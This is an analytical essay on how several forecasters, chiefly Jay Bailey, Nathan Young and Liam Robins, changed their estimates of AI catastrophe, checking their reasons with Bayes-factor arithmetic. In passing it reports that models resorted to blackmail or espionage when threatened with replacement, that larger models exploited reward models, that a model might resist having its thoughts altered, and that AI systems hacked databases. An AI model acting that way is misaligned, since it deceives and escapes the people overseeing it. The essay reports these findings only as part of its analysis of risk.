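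At the time, Bailey was about to join the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and he said so in the reply. The job gave him a motive to think that government attention helps. But people who already think so are also more likely to want such a job, so his taking it does little to show which came first. *About Jay Bailey*, his undated personal page, describes a special interest in building private and government institutions that can evaluate models. This fits the explanation that his belief came first, although he may have written the page after he was hired.

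Bailey later gave a good reason not to rely on anyone's sense of their own motives. He was applying for several jobs, including one on Google DeepMind's safety team, and promised people close to him that if he joined such a team he would donate everything he earned above the pay of a less lucrative job. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, he reports that the DeepMind job lost much of its appeal almost at once, though he had no offer yet and had never noticed the money affecting him. He also worried that working at such a company might lead him to decide, wrongly, that alignment was not so hard. This is only indirect evidence about a government post, where the salary is less tempting, but a small bias could produce a fall that needs a factor of only 1.3.

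### A shift in acceptable debate

Another respondent in the 2023 thread attributed a moderate fall in their p(doom) to a dramatic shift in the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. They said that their shorter timelines had partly offset the fall. They gave no numbers, so nobody can apply the size test, but unlike many people who gave such explanations, they weighed bad news against good.

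This reason is less directly tied to safety than Bailey's, since a subject can become respectable without anyone acting on it. One LessWrong commenter gave the example of climate change, which many Americans regard as close to an existential threat, though carbon taxes remain deeply unpopular in the US. Another strongly suspected that the US government would send in the FBI if it truly believed AI companies had a 25% chance of killing everyone, which is Bailey's revised figure. The attention AI risk received in 2023 fell far short of such a response.

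The respondent also no longer feared that the AI safety community were cranks, now that Hinton and Bengio supported them. On its own, this is a reason for a *higher* p(doom), because two eminent scientists had looked at the worry and found it sound. Their warnings could lower the risk by prompting action and still be evidence that the risk had been larger than a doubter supposed. Someone who says the warnings lowered their estimate is claiming that the action lowered it by more than the evidence raised it.

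As with Bailey, steerability appears further down this respondent's list. ChatGPT had made the respondent much more optimistic about reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well by those predictions. A follow-up, apparently by the same person, was somewhat less optimistic. It quoted Sherjil Ozair, a former DeepMind employee, who had found that larger models exploited the reward model more, so developers had to keep collecting new preferences to stop it from rewarding nonsense. The writer concluded that this kind of alignment was harder than it had looked, but did not revisit p(doom).

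### When government attention weakened

By the reversal test, Bailey's estimate should have gone back up if governments lost interest. On the invented figures above, it would have returned to 31% if they lost interest entirely, but the actual loss was only partial. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* (2025) described a year in which the industry's case for fast, lightly regulated development gained influence relative to warnings of catastrophe. In February 2025 the British government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute, which Longterm Wiki's *UK AISI* describes as a move away from existential risk towards nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and fraud. But after the renaming, the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* credited the institute with about 100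 technical experts and a remit that still included loss of control. In June 2026 AISI published a joint statement by Britain and Germany on developing advanced AI safely. Irving had called coordination important and under-resourced in *Why I joined AISI*, and when he left about two years later, he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that it still was.

A forecaster with Bailey's views might have gone from 25% to 27% during this period and then partway back, a change too small to distinguish from noise. At least one person, Daisy McGregor, who leads UK policy at Anthropic, was still giving the same reason in December 2025. She was less worried than she used to be and pointed to belated government efforts, according to The Strategist's *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025).

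Bailey's later posts give no new p(doom), but they show that one of his two reasons for comfort lasted and the other weakened. He seems to have still thought government work on AI worthwhile, since he spent eighteen months at AISI and afterwards expected to join the new Australian institute. He became less optimistic about the models after reading about an Anthropic experiment. The researchers recorded how a model's internal activity differed between a prompt in capital letters and the same prompt without capitals. They then added that difference to the model's activity during an unrelated prompt and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. About a fifth of the time, the model said yes and named something like loudness or shouting. Bailey inferred that future models would know when people were altering their thoughts and might work against it. He had not predicted this and concluded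 that alignment would be significantly harder than he had hoped.

This result should have pushed Bailey's p(doom) back towards 30% or past it if steerability was the main reason he lowered it in 2023, and should have mattered less if the main reason was governments. A new estimate from him, with a sentence on how he reached it, would be more informative about the original five-point reduction than any other evidence.

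### New arguments instead of new events

A 2024 LessWrong thread asked what had lowered people's p(doom) that year. One user listed several opinions they had changed. They had come to think that training data strongly affects both what AI systems can do and whether they are aligned, so choosing it carefully could make them safer. They now saw instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to seeking power and resources, as a matter of degree. They thought it misleading to expect AI to treat humans as humans have treated chimpanzees and gorillas. They also believed that human values, or whatever generates them, are simpler than most people assume.

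The list includes no events from 2024, whereas governments' reaction to GPT-4 was an event from 2023. The user may have read new experiments but cites none. A change of mind like this can still be justified. The textbook form of Bayes' theorem describes a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know, and so would learn nothing from an argument. Real people draw conclusions slowly, so coming across a convincing argument is an observation. Its Bayes factor is the probability of coming across an argument that good if AI will turn out safe, divided by the probability if AI will cause a catastrophe.

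That factor can be small, because clever people can make a decent case for many false claims. Suppose a LessWrong reader has an 80% chance of meeting a persuasive new argument for optimism in a given year if optimism is right, and a 60% chance if it is wrong. Meeting one then raises the odds that optimism is right by a factor of 1.3, the same factor Bailey needed. An argument that has survived years of criticism from capable opponents deserves a larger factor, because false arguments survive less often.

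A reader checking the size of the change would also need to know how much of the old estimate depended on the belief that the argument overturned. For example, a person might have given the comparison with gorillas a 50% chance of being a good guide, with a 40% chance of catastrophe if it was and 10% if it wasn't, for a total of 25%. If they then cut the comparison's chance to 25%, their p(doom) would fall to 17.5%, a reduction in the odds by a factor of about 1.6. If they had initially given the comparison only a 10% chance, dropping it altogether would lower their p(doom) from 13% to 10%. The user gave no such weights and no p(doom) before or after.

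The four opinions also overlap. If human values are simple, a model can learn them more easily from well-chosen data. The comparison with gorillas is frightening largely because of instrumental convergence, so someone who thinks power-seeking comes in degrees will already find it less worrying. The list may therefore contain only two independent reasons. The user also said they had shifted towards a different worldview, which suggests there might be just one.

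Dates are little help when someone lowers an estimate because of an argument. The timing test depends on when the person accepted the argument, which only they can report, and the reversal test can't be run until somebody refutes it. The user could have made both tests easier by stating what the new opinions predict. For example, if power-seeking in AI will be much more local than in humans, then AI agents on long tasks should rarely gather access or resources that the task doesn't require, and researchers can check whether they do.

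Another person in the same thread cited a rumour that large training runs were yielding less than before, which they thought more likely true than not. They expected only a small delay, but hoped that slower progress would give people more time to take in the situation. Someone replied that real evidence would not come until 2026 or 2027, in effect setting a date for the reversal test. By 2026 AI was disproving well-known mathematical conjectures, so the rumour should no longer provide much reassurance.

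The argument was that developers will probably aim for an AI that follows instructions, which would let people correct some of their mistakes after building it. The respondent's p(doom) had gone "steadily down" as they kept thinking about this. A steady fall makes sense if they kept finding new consequences of the idea, but if they were repeating the same reasoning, only the first pass should have counted. In another discussion, a commenter warned a pessimist that you can't update every time you rehearse your argument.

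People can also accept an argument without changing what they expect. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes finding Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster intellectually convincing, but not feeling that it was real and doing little about it. An incident involving a swarm of AI agents, Hugging Face and OpenAI finally made extinction or a serious loss of control within a few years seem plausible to the writer. If asked for a p(doom) in 2022, the writer might have given the number the argument implied or the much lower one they felt.

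Whether an event raises or lowers p(doom) depends on the argument used to interpret it. One LessWrong user lowered theirs because language models made it seem more likely that machines would understand what people mean by "good" before they could seriously deceive anyone. Another, in *How did LW update p(doom) after LLMs blew up*, raised theirs because of the same technology. They had doubted the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, and they took ChaosGPT, an agent built on a language model and told to destroy humanity, as overwhelming evidence for it. But ChaosGPT had that goal because a person typed it in, so it is better evidence that models do what their users tell them, which other people gave as a reason for lowering their estimates.

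## Nathan Young: from 5% to about 1%

Nathan Young, a forecaster and software developer, gave more reasons than Bailey for a larger change. In *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, Young (2025) wrote that his p(doom) had fallen "vibewise" from 5% to about 1% over a couple of years. He wrote the post in about half an hour and published it on 5 September 2025. He warned that he might be very wrong, and in a footnote he called the post a step towards a more robust calculation. He still thought AI was probably a very serious issue that needed study, but he did not think it necessarily had to be slowed down in the next two years.

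The post lists eleven considerations in two groups. The first concerns the risk to any civilisation roughly like ours, and the second concerns the world's particular situation since 2015. Young indicated whether each one raises or lowers the risk, but not by how much.

| Group | Consideration | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any civilisation | We may get only one attempt at AGI, and a bad outcome could be permanent | More |
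| Any civilisation | The median time available to get AI right is about six years | Unclear |
| Any civilisation | The world is less stable than it was, and China can challenge the United States | More |
| Any civilisation | People have often expected the end of the world, nearly always for bad reasons | Less |
| Any civilisation | Training on text seems to align models more than one might expect | Uncertain |
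| Our situation | Much ground remains to be covered, and expected dates for AGI are moving later | Less |
| Our situation | AI infrastructure looks very expensive | Uncertain |
| Our situation | Revenue is spreading across many companies, so governments can stand between them | Less |
| Our situation | Spread-out revenue makes huge data centres harder to justify | Less |
| Our situation | The public is coming to understand and dislike AI | Less |
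| Our situation | If China pulls ahead, the United States may pour money into AI | More |

Five items point to less risk, three point to more, and Young left the other three open. One of the open items is training on text, the usual explanation for why language models are so steerable. Young thought it had brought models much closer to human wishes than one might expect, and asked readers to imagine an AI trained mainly on the Civilization strategy games. But he also mentioned evidence that training a model to write faulty code can make it misbehave in many other ways. He added that developers might train future systems mainly by reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of from human writing.

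Young therefore does not list steerability as a reason for his lower estimate. It could still have contributed, since two years of using helpful models might lower a "vibewise" number without making him confident enough to list it as a reason. The post contains no direct evidence either way.

### How strong the reasons would have to be

A fall from 5% to 1% lowers the odds from 0.0526 to 0.0101, a factor of about 5.2. Suppose the three open items cancel out and each of the three "more risk" items raises the odds by a modest factor of 1.2, or 1.73 together. To offset that increase and still produce the fall, the five "less risk" items would then have to lower the odds by a factor of about 9 in total, or about 1.55 each.

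Five independent observations could plausibly lower his estimate that much. Each would need, for example, a 90% chance of appearing in a world where AI turns out safe and a 58% chance in a world heading for catastrophe. But two of the five are the same observation about revenue, and Young called the second one "part 2". Another is that people have been predicting the end of humanity for centuries. He presumably knew that when he said 5%, so it gives him no new reason to lower his estimate.

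That leaves later timelines, divided revenue and public dislike, each of which would now have to be about 2.1 times as likely in the safe world as in the catastrophic one. For public dislike, this could mean a 90% chance in the safe world and a 43% chance in the catastrophic one. A gap that wide is hard to explain, because dangerous AI would also give people reasons to dislike it.

The factor of 1.2 is only an illustration, and the answer depends on it:

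| Each "more risk" item raises the odds by | "Less risk" items must supply together | Each, if all five count | Each, if three count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.2 | 1.39 | 1.73 |
| 1.2 | 9.0 | 1.55 | 2.08 |
| 1.5 | 17.6 | 1.77 | 2.60 |
| 2.0 | 41.7 | 2.11 | 3.47 |

Among the alarming items, the idea that humanity gets only one attempt at AGI is also old, and Young admitted in a footnote that he might be counting US–China rivalry twice. Removing the old item and merging the other two leaves one alarming item. If it raises the risk by a factor of 1.2, the three reassuring items would each need to lower it by a factor of about 1.8. That is more plausible than 2.1, but still a large effect to attribute to public opinion.

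The three surviving reasons are not fully independent either, because all of them depend largely on government. Later timelines leave more time to regulate, many competing companies are easier to govern than one giant, and a public hostile to AI will support restrictions. When a commenter asked what the worlds without doom would look like, Young said he expected governance to sit between many AI actors, stop any one of them from controlling everything, and tax them to pay for this.

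The good news may therefore affect only one step of his estimate. Suppose Young's 5% came from a 50% chance that governments would fail to cope and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they failed, with no risk if they succeeded. To bring the total down to 1%, the chance that governments fail would have to drop from 50% to 10%. That would require evidence strong enough to cut the odds of failure by a factor of 9, even before counting any bad news.

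One commenter doubted that divided revenue was good news. Preventing every company from releasing a dangerous system requires a failure rate close to zero, which seems much harder to achieve with 20 or 30 companies racing one another than with three. If this difficulty cancels the benefit of divided revenue, only timelines and public dislike remain to explain the lower estimate, and each must contribute a factor of 3 to the reduction.

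An item that Young labelled unclear also looks like bad news by his own standard. He wrote that if humanity had only ten years to get AI right, it should stop building AI now, because he didn't think people were competent enough to manage it. In his next item, he put the median at about six years. (He counted from a ChatGPT launch in about 2024, but it launched in November 2022, which makes the period just over seven years.) Half the probability lies below the median, so a total risk of 1% implies at most a 2% chance of catastrophe even in those shorter periods. Someone might believe this, perhaps because most mismanagement would fall short of doom, but it is hard to reconcile with the advice to stop.

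Nearly all the reassurance also comes from facts about our particular situation, which Young wrote matter far less than the risk to any civilisation, unless that underlying risk is close to 50%. Four of his five "less risk" items are of this kind, and the fifth is the old argument about predictions of the end of the world. This is partly to be expected, since current events can change in two years while the risk to civilisations in general doesn't. But if current events matter so little, they are unlikely to cut the odds by a factor of five.

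Young's starting estimate was also imprecise. The page for a podcast episode, *#8 Nathan Young on forecasting, AI risk & regulation* (2024), gave his p(doom) in April of that year as 2–9%. A fall from 9% to 1% cuts the odds by a factor of 9.8, while a fall from 2% to 1% cuts them by a factor of only 2. If "like 1%" meant 1.5%, the factor from 2% would be 1.3, which is small enough to come from wording and rounding. His reasons could easily support a change that small, but they have trouble supporting the fall from 5% that he announced.

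### What readers asked

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the same problem without doing the arithmetic. They were unclear on why all these considerations together should lower p(doom) from 5% to 1%, and wanted to hear more. Young did not answer there, and his closest reply was on LessWrong, where he told the commenter who had asked about the worlds without doom that his numbers were "vibes, not predictions".

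The exchange that followed showed that Young's estimate depended heavily on what he meant by doom. The commenter thought humans would still have lost all power in a world divided among five AI systems, or 40 billion. Young asked whether today's world, divided among about a thousand large companies, was like that. The commenter answered that people run those companies. If Young's p(doom) leaves out a future in which many competing AIs run everything under some form of regulation, his 1% covers fewer outcomes than most people's estimates do. This would explain the fall only if he had counted such futures when he said 5%.

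Several readers objected that the list left out what they saw as the main question, which was how hard it is to control systems much smarter than people. One said all of Young's factors were small by comparison if alignment turned out to be hard. Another agreed that models had turned out less misaligned than most people on LessWrong had predicted, but saw no breakthrough in giving them values. This reader cited Anthropic's tests in which Claude 4 resorted to blackmail while acting as an agent. A third reader thought about two-thirds of the apparent good behaviour came from language models having few goals of any kind.

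A forecaster explaining a change doesn't have to mention what stayed the same, so Young had no reason to list alignment among the causes of the fall if his view of it hadn't changed. But that view limits how much the other items can lower his estimate. If someone thinks most of the danger comes from technical difficulty, news about revenue and public opinion affects only a small part of their estimate.

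In an undated note in *Nathan Young's Shortform*, Young compared the competence needed to build AGI with the competence needed to align it. If aligning AGI takes no more competence than building it, any civilisation able to create AGI can probably also make it safe, but if alignment takes much more, the problem is likely to be hard. The note does not settle which case we are in and gives no new estimate.

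### Judgements that are hard to put into words

The best defence of Young's post is that his list may summarise a judgement he can't fully express. An experienced nurse can sense that a patient is getting worse before any single measurement looks alarming. When a doctor asks why, she may mention the patient's colour and breathing, though neither would justify her level of concern. She has combined dozens of small signs and named the two that are easiest to describe. If we applied a size test to those two alone, we would reject her judgement even if it was right.

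Young could have been in a similar position. He had followed AI for years, and his eleven items may be the parts of a much larger impression that were easiest to name. He has also defended rough numbers in general, arguing in *All of Nathan Young's Comments + Replies* that giving numbers is better than giving none, and that thinking carefully about them is better still. Another user was sympathetic but worried about normalising numbers when nobody can tell how the forecaster reached them, and wanted people to share their beliefs in a form that others could rerun with their own assumptions.

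Research on forecasting tournaments offers evidence on whether a poor explanation is a sign of a poor forecast. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to analyse the explanations people wrote for their forecasts in several tournaments. The participants ranged from paid online workers to superforecasters, who have top records on short-range questions that events can settle. In their explanations, the best forecasters more often weighed conflicting considerations, tried to reconcile them, and compared the question with similar past cases. Training and teamwork, which made forecasts more accurate, also made explanations more like those of superforecasters.

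Written explanations therefore carry some information about accuracy. Young's post does fairly well on two of these features. It includes considerations on both sides, which many people's lists do not, and it compares fear of AI with earlier predictions of the end of the world. It does poorly at reconciling the two sides, because it doesn't explain how the eleven labels lead to 1%. But the study found patterns across many forecasts and people, so it is only mild evidence against a single post that Young wrote in half an hour.

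The tournament questions also had answers. The nurse's intuition deserves trust because she has seen many patients and soon found out what happened to each. Nobody has had that kind of practice with human extinction. A good record of forecasting elections or wars should earn a person some trust, but it can't show whether their intuition about superintelligence reflects the risk or just their surroundings. That intuition might combine dozens of real observations about AI, or it might equally come from friends who have stopped worrying or a chatbot that is pleasant to work with, and it would probably feel the same to them either way.

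Appealing to tacit judgement therefore supports Young's estimate more than his explanation. He may have been right to say 1%, but the eleven items alone don't give readers enough reason to make the same change.

Some readers thought Young should not have published his p(doom). One said they would have voted for the post without it, because a probability of doom is a prediction whatever its author calls it. That critic withdrew a downvote after rereading Young's caveats. Young answered that people who downvote a clear list of considerations for failing to meet very high standards discourage disagreement. In his shortform he conceded that it wasn't a great article, but wondered whether a community that wants people to think about AI should penalise those who do. Leaving out the two numbers would have made the post look more careful, but readers could not have checked whether his reasons were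 strong enough to support the change.

Another commenter reasonably suggested that such impressions can be sound if they come from seeing many mechanisms at work. The commenter added that forecasters should then revise them in response to evidence, and break them down into their parts if they want to persuade others. Events in 2026 provided some of that evidence.

### When timelines shortened again

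Young said that expected dates for AGI were moving later, and in 2025 this was true of several prominent forecasters. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) tracks the forecasts of the people behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Three of them moved their dates later over that year. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers was late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

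The claim fits less well with the period Young said he was describing. He was comparing his mood with that of a couple of years earlier, and a commenter pointed out that timelines had lengthened since early 2025 but not since 2023. Over the longer run, timelines had become much shorter. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median forecast on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, had once been about 50 years away. In February 2026 it was 2033.

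In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed the delay, moving Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. The main evidence came from METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete, judged by how long they take a person. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, down from 5.5 for both. FutureSearch, which had been more cautious from the start, moved its forecast only from 2032 to 2031.

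*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again in August. The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected that, sometime in 2027, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI, unless developers deliberately slowed down. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration.

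Young should therefore no longer count later timelines as a reason for a lower estimate. If that reason had cut his estimate by a factor of 2.1, dropping it would raise the estimate from 1% to about 2%. If the earlier dates also raise the risk by the same factor, his estimate would be about 4%, most of the way back to his original 5%.

His argument about data centres weakened too. He had thought that companies sharing the revenue would struggle to justify spending enormous sums on them, though he asked someone careful to check the costs. A commenter replied that most computing power was going, or would soon go, to serving paying customers, so companies would keep building as long as that was profitable. Even if a slump ruined the leading companies, new owners could buy their data centres cheaply. By early 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing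 about tenfold a year and had reached the $10 billion range.

Young's belief that governments are much stronger than companies held up better, but strong governments do not always push for safety. FutureSearch reports that the US defence secretary designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 because the company refused to go beyond certain limits in its work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon also threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic remove safety guardrails. A federal judge blocked the designation.

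Young gave no revised p(doom) in his later comments. Around the beginning of 2026, he counted himself among people who think it is "very likely not the end of the world". That description is consistent with both 5% and 1%, and he wrote it before the forecasts of 2026 moved closer.

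## Liam Robins: cut to 2.76% in 2025, raised to 17.42% in 2026

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, said how strong he thought nearly all of his reasons were, whereas Young's readers had to supply those judgments themselves before they could check his reasons. In June 2025, Robins had just debated AI risk with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, who thinks AI has a roughly 50% chance of killing everyone within our lifetimes. Robins admitted that his own p(doom) had come mostly from vibes and set out to work through it step by step.

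In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) reached an inside-view estimate of 30.63%, then cut it to 2.76%, mostly because other people were less worried than his own reasoning implied he should be. Fourteen months later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) called that cut a mistake.

### From eleven claims to 30.63%

Shapira lists eleven claims and argues that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. Robins gave nine probabilities. He merged the claim that AI abilities will rise at a manageable pace with the one about safe development. He gave no number for the claim that "doomerism" is bad reasoning, because he thought optimists had the same trouble predicting the future. The table shows his answers in the original post, in his revision eleven days later, and in 2026.

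| Claim | 12 June 2025 | 23 June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming by 2040 | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| People would catch and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
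| People can align superintelligence if they try | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Peace follows if they succeed | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Misaligned superintelligence spares us | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **Inside view** | **30.63%** | **37.5%** | **42.22%** |
| **Published estimate** | **2.76%** | **3.38%** | **17.42%** |

Robins combined the answers in a flowchart. A reader can reproduce its totals to within a hundredth of a percentage point by assuming two routes to doom. In the first, a misaligned AI takes over. This requires every protective claim except the one about peace to be false, and with his original answers the chance is 0.85 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.99, or 18.47%. In the second, the AI is aligned or otherwise no threat, but peace doesn't follow. This adds 12.16 percentage points.

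So about two-fifths of the original inside view came from futures in which alignment was not the problem. Robins discusses permanent dictatorship and wars between rival superintelligences among these futures, and many people could survive either. Yet he ended the post by describing 2.76% as the chance that you and everyone you love will be dead within 15 years.

On his podcast, Shapira warned that the claims overlap too much to multiply their probabilities cleanly. Multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier protections have failed. For example, an AI with no moral goodness would presumably also be less likely to want what people want by default. If Robins didn't assume those earlier failures when he gave his probabilities, his inside-view estimate was somewhat too low.

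### Three reasons to cut the estimate

Robins then applied what he called Bayes factors, all below 1 because he thought each piece of evidence was less likely in a world heading for doom than in a safe one. He gave 0.75 for the long record of failed prophecies about the end of humanity and 0.2 for the opinion of superforecasters, citing an average estimate of 0.12% from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. He gave 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials, who had the best information, did not seem alarmed.

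Robins calculated his 2025 estimate as 30.63% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.76%. The three factors multiply to 0.09. On a logarithmic scale, the factor for superforecasters accounts for two-thirds of the cut and the factor for developers and officials for another fifth, so nearly nine-tenths of the cut came from deference.

A factor of 0.2 is a strong claim about superforecasters. It means they were five times as likely to be this calm in a safe world as in a doomed one, say 90% against 18%. But unless the danger was already visible in 2023, they would have seen much the same history and chatbots in either world. If they had a 60% chance of being calm in the doomed world, the factor would be 0.67. Robins defended his figure mainly by asking why anyone should trust other people's answers if superforecasters can't find a good one. That supports giving superforecasters more weight than other people,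 but it doesn't show how often they would be calm before a catastrophe.

The factors also overlap. Superforecasters routinely compare questions with similar past cases, so their low estimates probably already reflect the failed prophecies. They could also see that developers were pressing ahead. If their estimates include both considerations, only the factor of 0.2 should remain, which would lower an inside view of 30.63% to about 8%.

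Readers also disputed the evidence that insiders were calm. One self-identified government official thought Robins greatly overestimated what top officials know about new risks and would have dropped the point. Another reader quoted Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, who had called the underlying risk "pretty high" but expressed faith that humanity would rise to meet it.

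### Multiplying the wrong quantity

Robins got 2.76% by multiplying his inside-view probability of 30.63% by a Bayes factor of 0.09, but a Bayes factor should multiply odds. A probability of 30.63% is odds of 0.442. Multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives 0.0397, which is a probability of 3.8%. His published estimate therefore cuts the odds by a further factor of 1.4, and he gave no reason for this.

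The mistake has little effect here because odds and probabilities are similar when both are small. It is severe at higher values, where someone whose inside view was 99% would end at 8.9% by Robins's method and 90% by the correct one. Evidence that favoured doom could also produce an impossible answer, since a factor of 4 would turn 30.63% into 122.5%.

Within a day, a commenter called Jason pointed out that these factors limited the result to between 0% and 9%, whatever the eleven claims showed. The 9% ceiling exists only because Robins multiplied probabilities. If he had multiplied odds, a high enough inside view could have produced any answer up to 100%.

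A more charitable reading is that Robins was taking a weighted average, since multiplying a probability by 0.2 is the same as averaging it with zero, with 20% of the weight on your own view and 80% on the zero. Robins later described the calculation this way, writing that he had given superforecasters a weight of 80% in 2025. Averaging is a legitimate way to defer to someone, but this reading requires treating the superforecasters' estimate as zero instead of 0.12%. It also requires treating the failed prophecies and calm insiders as two more estimates of exactly zero.

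### Where 37.5% and 3.38% came from

The 2026 post gives the earlier estimate as 3.38%, from an inside view of 37.5%. Both figures come from the revision of 23 June 2025, although the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum still has the original ones. Robins had read an Anthropic study in which many leading models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage in simulated scenarios, when their goals conflicted or someone threatened to replace them. He cut his probability that AGI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. That lowered the probability of the claim about conquering the universe from 50% to 25% and raised the inside view to 37.5%. He kept the three factors and again mistakenly multiplied the probability by them instead of the odds, which gave 3.38% rather than 5.1%.

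The study cut Robins's odds of alignment by default by a factor of 3.8. Two earlier papers on misbehaving models had together cut those odds by a factor of 2.25, lowering the probability from about 60%, his estimate a year before the original post, to 40%. But the new study raised his published p(doom) by only 0.6 of a percentage point, because his method counted just 9% of any increase in his inside-view estimate.

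Robins gave a higher number the following month, in Shapira's podcast episode *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (July 2025). He began at 3% and softened his factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 during the conversation, which raised his estimate to 8%. Shapira explained that a Bayes factor multiplies odds, but neither of them noticed that Robins was multiplying a probability. Multiplying the odds would have given 12%. Shapira considers anything from 10% to 90% reasonable, and he allowed a margin of error to include Robins's 8%, though 12% would have been within the range without it.

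### Whether he chose the factors to fit

Robins wrote that before starting he had believed p(doom) was between 1% and 5%. His result fell near the middle of that range, and Jason suspected that Robins would have picked larger or smaller factors if his analysis of the claims had come out differently. The 2026 post strengthens that suspicion. In it, Robins wrote that the inside view had "seemed far too high for me", so he had reduced it to account for biases and for considerations the model left out.

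He had raised the problem himself in 2025, telling readers to be sceptical when somebody produces a long argument for what they already believed. He promised that he had not set out to confirm his view and had been open to a much higher or lower result, but acknowledged that he might have made a mistake, been lucky or had good intuitions. When Shapira pointed out on the podcast that the answer matched his gut feeling of 3%, he replied that his gut feeling was 3% because he had already been thinking roughly in terms of these factors.

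This could be true, since a person can absorb superforecasters' opinions long before writing down a number for them. But then the calculation describes his intuition and gives no independent support for it, so the agreement between the two should not have made him more confident in either.

Robins's later behaviour suggests that he wasn't choosing factors to protect a particular number. He left them alone when the inside view rose to 37.5%, but this is weak evidence, because with a combined factor of 0.09, any inside view between 11% and 56% gives an answer between 1% and 5%. The podcast provides stronger evidence. He accepted changes there that took him to 8%, outside his original range, even though he said his gut feeling was still about 5%. Someone determined to protect a number would have resisted those changes. A conclusive test would have required him to choose the factors before he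 knew the inside view, or to ask someone else to choose them.

The estimate also depends on which factors Robins included, and all three lowered it. Shapira suggested adding the Earth's past mass extinctions, which Robins reasonably rejected as weak evidence about one particular danger in the next 20 years. Shapira also had a better example. Robins had described developers as calm about the risk, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic as the only exception among company heads, but Shapira pointed to the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which the heads of several leading AI companies signed.

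### What changed by August 2026

Robins had changed three of the nine probabilities. He now thought AGI by 2040 more likely, because AI agents had improved greatly and AI had made breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. On its own, this change raises the inside view from 37.5% to 42.0%. He was also less confident that intelligence brings moral goodness, which raises it further to 46.9%. But he had become more hopeful that people would catch a misaligned AGI in time, which lowers it to 42.2%. Several alarming but survivable incidents had drawn the attention of companies and governments, and he took them as evidence that danger would grow gradually instead of arriving all at once.

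The net change multiplies the odds by 1.22. Rewording a survey question can shift estimates by more than that, so the evidence about the claims hardly changed his inside view.

Part of this evidence may also be older than it looks. Robins attributed lowering his probability for moral goodness to 15% in 2026 partly to a shift in his philosophical "vibes" and partly to AI systems that had done things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into other organisations' databases. He called the evidence fairly weak. In July 2025, after Shapira argued that highly intelligent psychopaths exist and never reason their way out of psychopathy, Robins had already said that someone could plausibly argue him down to 20% or even 15%, though he wanted to hear the other side first.

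The larger changes were to the three factors. He dropped the one for failed prophecies, arguing that most such prophecies came from cranks and zealots, whereas Nobel laureates and leading researchers were warning about AI. The only comparable case he could think of was nuclear weapons. He also argued that nobody could ever look back on a past human extinction, so we can learn nothing from its absence. The 2025 post had already mentioned this second argument in brackets. It doesn't apply to every failed prophecy. People would have survived to record the mass famines that writers on overpopulation predicted, so the failure of those predictions is some evidence about how far to trust people who predict disaster.

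He also dropped the factor for developers and officials, calling his earlier trust in them "incredibly politically naive". Developers might think the risk is worth taking, or want to stop but feel trapped in a race. Officials might have missed the danger or been afraid to mention it. Insiders were also no longer silent. As of July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including company leaders, had signed a statement asking the US government to help pace development.

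Robins does well on the reversal test for this factor. He had said on the podcast that he would make it much weaker if people inside the companies began to signal worry, and when they did, he removed it.

He still deferred to superforecasters, but less. Their median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was now 0.88%, according to his post, which cites a survey that the institute reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Having found no rule for combining their view with his, he gave theirs a weight of 60%:

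*0.88% + 0.4 × (42.22% − 0.88%) = 17.42%*

Robins argued that superforecasters earn their reputation on short-range questions, and that they had badly underestimated AI. They had given a 2.3% chance to an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, later found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months.

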